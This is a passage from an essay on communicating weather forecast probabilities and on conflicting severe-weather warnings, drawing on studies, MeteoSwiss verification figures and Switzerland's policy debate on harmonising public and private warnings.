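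The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* describes a review of 25 years of research and adds no new experiment. It concludes that people can understand probability forecasts and could find them more useful for decisions. The Met Office has some stake in that conclusion because it has already introduced ensemble-based forecasts across its website and app.

*Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), an earlier internal review, draws heavily on a 2022 literature survey by Ripberger and colleagues, who identified 327 relevant studies. Nearly all the studies that compared probability forecasts with single predictions favoured probabilities. But a study could count in favour if people made better decisions, understood more or merely trusted the forecast more, and higher trust alone isn't a success by the standard used in this report.

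People misread probabilities under fairly specific conditions, most of which a forecaster can avoid.

- The forecaster doesn't define the event. People understand "30%" but often don't know what it is 30% of. Most choose the right meaning when one of the options is that 30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area.
- The forecaster uses a vague word such as "possible". People interpret such words very differently, so the number should stand beside the word, as in "possible (20% chance)".
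- The same words describe hazards of different severity. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%.
- The risk has changed. A moderate risk worries people more if it has risen from low than if it has fallen from high, even though the risk is now the same.
- The forecaster describes the other side of the same odds. People tend to think a forecast is more accurate if it gives a 70% chance of sun than if it gives a 30% chance of rain.

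The evidence doesn't settle whether percentages or frequencies ("3 in 10") are clearer. In the salting experiment, the two led to similar expenses.

In the Swiss survey by Popovic and colleagues, 84% of respondents agreed that they were interested in seeing the uncertainty in a severe weather warning, such as an 80% chance that the storm will occur. Even in the group with the least education, about 76% agreed. But such a statement is easy to agree with, and the survey didn't test whether respondents would use the figure well.

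### A record that people can use

The usefulness of a probability depends on its source, and CustomWeather's week-ahead percentages were worse than having none. Providers could help by publishing how their past warnings turned out. In *How to best evaluate and communicate the value of severe weather warnings?*, Wapler and Sivle (2025) asked 66 experts, mostly researchers and forecasters, what such information should contain.

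Of these experts, 57 wanted to know how accurate warnings were about location, 55 about timing and 50 about severity. They rated the information equally useful for increasing trust and for making decisions (4.3 out of 5). Visitors to an open house at the German weather service, who voted by dropping chips into ballot boxes, favored decision-making over increasing trust by 76 chips to 42.

Experts and visitors also disagreed about how to publish the information. 48 of the experts favoured social media for the general public, while visitors most often chose video tutorials. Some in both groups liked including it in the warning itself, which seems best for someone making a decision on a Friday evening. These are only opinions, though, and about a fifth of the experts said their answers on format were guesses. Somebody still needs to test whether people make better decisions when they can see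 a record.

A useful record has to address the question the user faces. For the friends, it might read: "Storm warnings for this lake, issued the evening before. A storm followed 18 of 60 warnings. We missed 2 of 20 storms." That fits on a phone screen and includes the hazard, place, lead time, false alarms and misses. Both kinds of error need to be included because a service could reduce its false alarms by hardly ever warning, or its misses by warning every day.

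MeteoSwiss' *How severe weather warnings are prepared* reports that the service's severe weather warnings have an average hit rate of 86% and a false alarm ratio of 20%, against targets of at least 85% and at most 30%. Many providers publish less than this, but an average can hide large differences between types of weather. If the service warned of 81 out of 90 gales and rainstorms but only 5 out of 10 thunderstorms, its overall hit rate would still be 86%, and a sailor relying on that figure would overestimate the chance of being warned of a thunderstorm.

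More detailed figures are less certain because each is based on fewer cases. With storms following 18 of 60 warnings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 43%. For a single small lake, a service might do better to pool the records of similar lakes and tell users it has done so.

Users also need to know how likely an event must be before a service issues a warning. As of 2023, MeteoSwiss issued a warning when the chance of a severe event exceeded 70%, according to Popovic and colleagues. If its probabilities are reliable, fewer than 30% of those warnings will be false alarms, which fits the target. But a day without a warning could still have a 60% chance of a storm. People with a threshold as low as the boat party's can't assume that it's safe enough to sail because there is no warning. The friends should also look for diagonal shading on MeteoSwiss's hazard map, which marks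 less likely dangers.

Many services now warn about impacts, such as blocked roads, as well as the weather, and some of these warnings are hard to score. If a warning persuades drivers to stay at home and the roads stay clear, the warning looks like a false alarm. Wapler and Sivle point out that impact data alone can't easily separate these cases from warnings that were wrong. A record should therefore show whether the predicted weather arrived, separately from whether it did any damage.

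### Feedback and explanations

Another approach is to monitor people's trust and tell them when it seems too high or too low. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment from the University of Western Australia, tested this alongside a more informative display. Participants managed missions by uncrewed vehicles and accepted or rejected an automated aid's advice. Each participant used the aid with both low and high transparency; the high-transparency version revealed more about the automation. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants also received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

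Higher transparency helped participants use the aid more accurately, but the feedback did not. Higher transparency also shortened decision times, reduced participants' perceived workload and increased their trust.

The likely reason is that the feedback contained a warning to be careful but no new information about the advice. Someone who learns that they have been too trusting may start to reject good advice along with bad. An app's warning label that reads "forecasts can be wrong" has the same weakness. A map that shows thunderstorms forming 20 miles from the lake, however, gives the friends a reason to doubt an icon of light rain that afternoon.

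Feedback might still work in another form, since the experiment tested only one instruction, in a task that has little to do with weather. A message such as "you have ignored nine of our last ten frost warnings, and frost followed six of them" would at least contain evidence.

More explanation isn't always better either. When the fictional assistant Theta explained its answers, people followed both its right and wrong answers more often. Explanations seem to help when people can check them against something, and citations in AI answers help mainly when people open them. This suggests that a weather app should show the radar, the time of the last update and how much the models' forecasts differ, rather than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

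### Whether there should be only one warning

These remedies all keep several sources. Another proposal would remove the conflict by having a single body warn the public. Its supporters argue that contradictory warnings confuse people and lead them to look for more information when they should be acting. The Swiss experiment with rain warnings gives this argument some support, since respondents were less inclined to cancel their party when the warnings didn't match.

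Weyrich also asked those respondents what they would prefer. About 44% wanted a single harmonised warning from the national authorities for each event, 19% wanted several warnings that could look different, 12% wanted several that could differ in content, and 25% had no preference. The respondents had just read two warnings, which didn't match for most of them, and this may have made a single warning more appealing.

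Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues that speaking with one voice hides real uncertainty. If two competent forecasters put the chance of a flood at 20% and 60%, people who hear only an agreed 40% don't learn how unsure the experts are. Su and colleagues similarly warn forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for agreement. In their snow experiment, a wrong forecast reduced trust far more than disagreement did, so a provider that copied a worse forecast to avoid conflict would probably lose trust once the snow arrived.

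Part of this dispute disappears if a single authority gives one instruction and also admits its uncertainty. For example, it could tell people to move their cars uphill and add that its models give different flood forecasts. People would still lack an independent check on the authority, which matters most when the authority is wrong.

### What Switzerland decided

Switzerland has examined these options more thoroughly than most countries. After a wet summer in 2014, the member of parliament Karl Vogler asked the government to examine ways to make public and private warnings uniform, because their different colours and levels confused people. The Bundesrat, the Swiss federal government, responded with *Notwendige Vereinheitlichungen bei den Anbietern von Unwetterwarnungen* (2017), a report on harmonising severe weather warnings.

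The government considered banning private warnings, banning them only while an official warning of level 4 or 5 (the two highest) was in force, and requiring companies to adopt all or part of the official scale. It rejected all three options. Each would have restricted economic freedom and, for the national broadcaster, media freedom, and the government did not think the danger was great enough to justify that. It knew of no case in which differences between warnings had caused damage.

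That last argument is fairly weak, because if a family stayed in a flooding house after an app looked less alarming than the official warning, investigators would probably record only that the family had ignored a warning. Still, justifying a ban requires better evidence than an imagined example.

MeteoSwiss then sought a voluntary agreement with the companies and the broadcaster, and in talks in 2015 and 2016 it proposed common scales from level 3 upwards. The other providers wanted a say in official warnings from level 4 upwards, but the government refused because it regards warning the public as the state's job. Common rules for level 4 alone would have achieved little, because only nine of the 172 wind, rain and snow events of level 3 or above between 2014 and 2016 reached level 4, and none reached level 5. MeteoSwiss ended the talks on common levels in spring 2017, though the two sides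 agreed to keep meeting.

Swiss law gives the official warning priority in an emergency. At level 4 or 5, the federal agencies can require licensed radio and television stations to broadcast a warning unchanged within 30 minutes. The Swiss call this the "single official voice". This power had been used only once by 2023, and it doesn't stop companies from issuing their own warnings at the same time.

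More recent plans focus on getting official warnings onto people's phones and into other companies' software. In October 2025, the government opened a consultation on its *Multikanalstrategie zur Information, Warnung und Alarmierung der Bevölkerung* (2025), a strategy for the channels that carry warnings. It would introduce cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone in an area, and supply warnings in a format that other software can read. An app could then show the official warning next to its own forecast without retyping or summarising it.

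Software also needs a way to identify official warnings. The World Meteorological Organization keeps a register of the authorities that issue warnings, and *What the weather will do* (Kaltenberger, Schaffhauser and Staudinger, 2020) describes how a growing number of services use it to collect official warnings from around the world. An AI assistant that checked a feed of these warnings before answering could avoid some of the mistakes assistants make when they rely on web pages.

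### Common colours, independent forecasts

MeteoSwiss proposed a middle course between a single voice and no coordination, in which providers would share a scale but make their own forecasts. The thresholds in the Bundesrat's report show what this would change. Suppose all four Swiss providers expect 20 cm of snow in the lowlands within 24 hours.

| | MeteoSwiss | SRF Meteo | Meteonews | Meteocentrale |
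| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 3 starts at | 15 cm | 25 cm | 5 cm | 15 cm |
| Level 4 starts at | 30 cm | 40 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm |
| Warning for 20 cm | level 3 | level 2 | level 4 | level 4 |

The providers agree about the snow but issue three different levels. If they all used MeteoSwiss's thresholds, everyone would show level 3. If Meteonews then forecast 35 cm, it would show level 4, and users would know that it expected more snow than the others. Differences in colour would then reflect differences in the forecasts, and no provider would have to change its forecast.

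This seems the best of the options, but it has drawbacks. Providers chose their thresholds partly to suit different customers, and a level that suits a fire brigade may be too high for someone with a greenhouse. The experts that Wapler and Sivle surveyed disagreed even about the thresholds for official warnings. About a third thought their country issued its lowest-level warnings too often, and about a quarter thought it issued its highest-level warnings too rarely.

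Common thresholds for snow depth or wind speed also aren't enough. Suppose two providers forecast a 50% chance of 20 cm of snow. If one warns only above 70% and the other warns from 40%, only the second will issue a level 3 warning. Providers would need to agree on a probability threshold as well or, better, print the forecast probability on the warning so that users can apply their own threshold.

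The Swiss government also suggested that an outside institution check official and private warnings by the same method, but the idea lapsed when the talks ended. Such a comparison could have shown people which provider to trust on hail or wind, and would have made it hard for any provider to choose only the measures on which it did well.

### What a person can do when sources conflict

Most people can't wait for such reforms. Nobody has tested the following steps together, but each addresses a mistake that the evidence suggests people are likely to make.

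1. Check that the sources really conflict. Compare the hazard, place, period and time of issue, and remember that an icon may show only the most likely weather and that providers use colours differently.
2. Decide how large a risk would justify acting, before looking at more forecasts. Divide the cost of the precaution by the loss it would prevent. A rough figure is enough, since the main danger is to treat 15% as "unlikely" when 5% is reason to act.
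3. Read the official warning itself. A summary can be out of date or wrong, as the false cancellation of Hawaii's tsunami warning showed. Three apps that repeat the warning are still one source.
4. Ask whether the more reassuring source would have shown this danger. If an app doesn't forecast squalls, its rain icon is no evidence against one.
5. Don't split the difference between a warning and an icon. Start from how often the danger follows such a warning, and lower that figure only if the other source has a good record for the same hazard. Without such a record, it is safer to leave the figure where it is.
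6. Look for another opinion only if it could change the decision and there is time. During a tornado warning, people should shelter first and check from there.

These steps won't always favour the official source. A gardener who sees a 20% chance of frost in a private app should cover the seedlings if that takes five minutes, even if the weather service has issued no warning.

The second step nearly decides the question for the friends, because even the app's favourable forecast leaves the risk well above their threshold. Instead of comparing more apps, they could ask the boat's owner to move the booking to Sunday, which might save the deposit.
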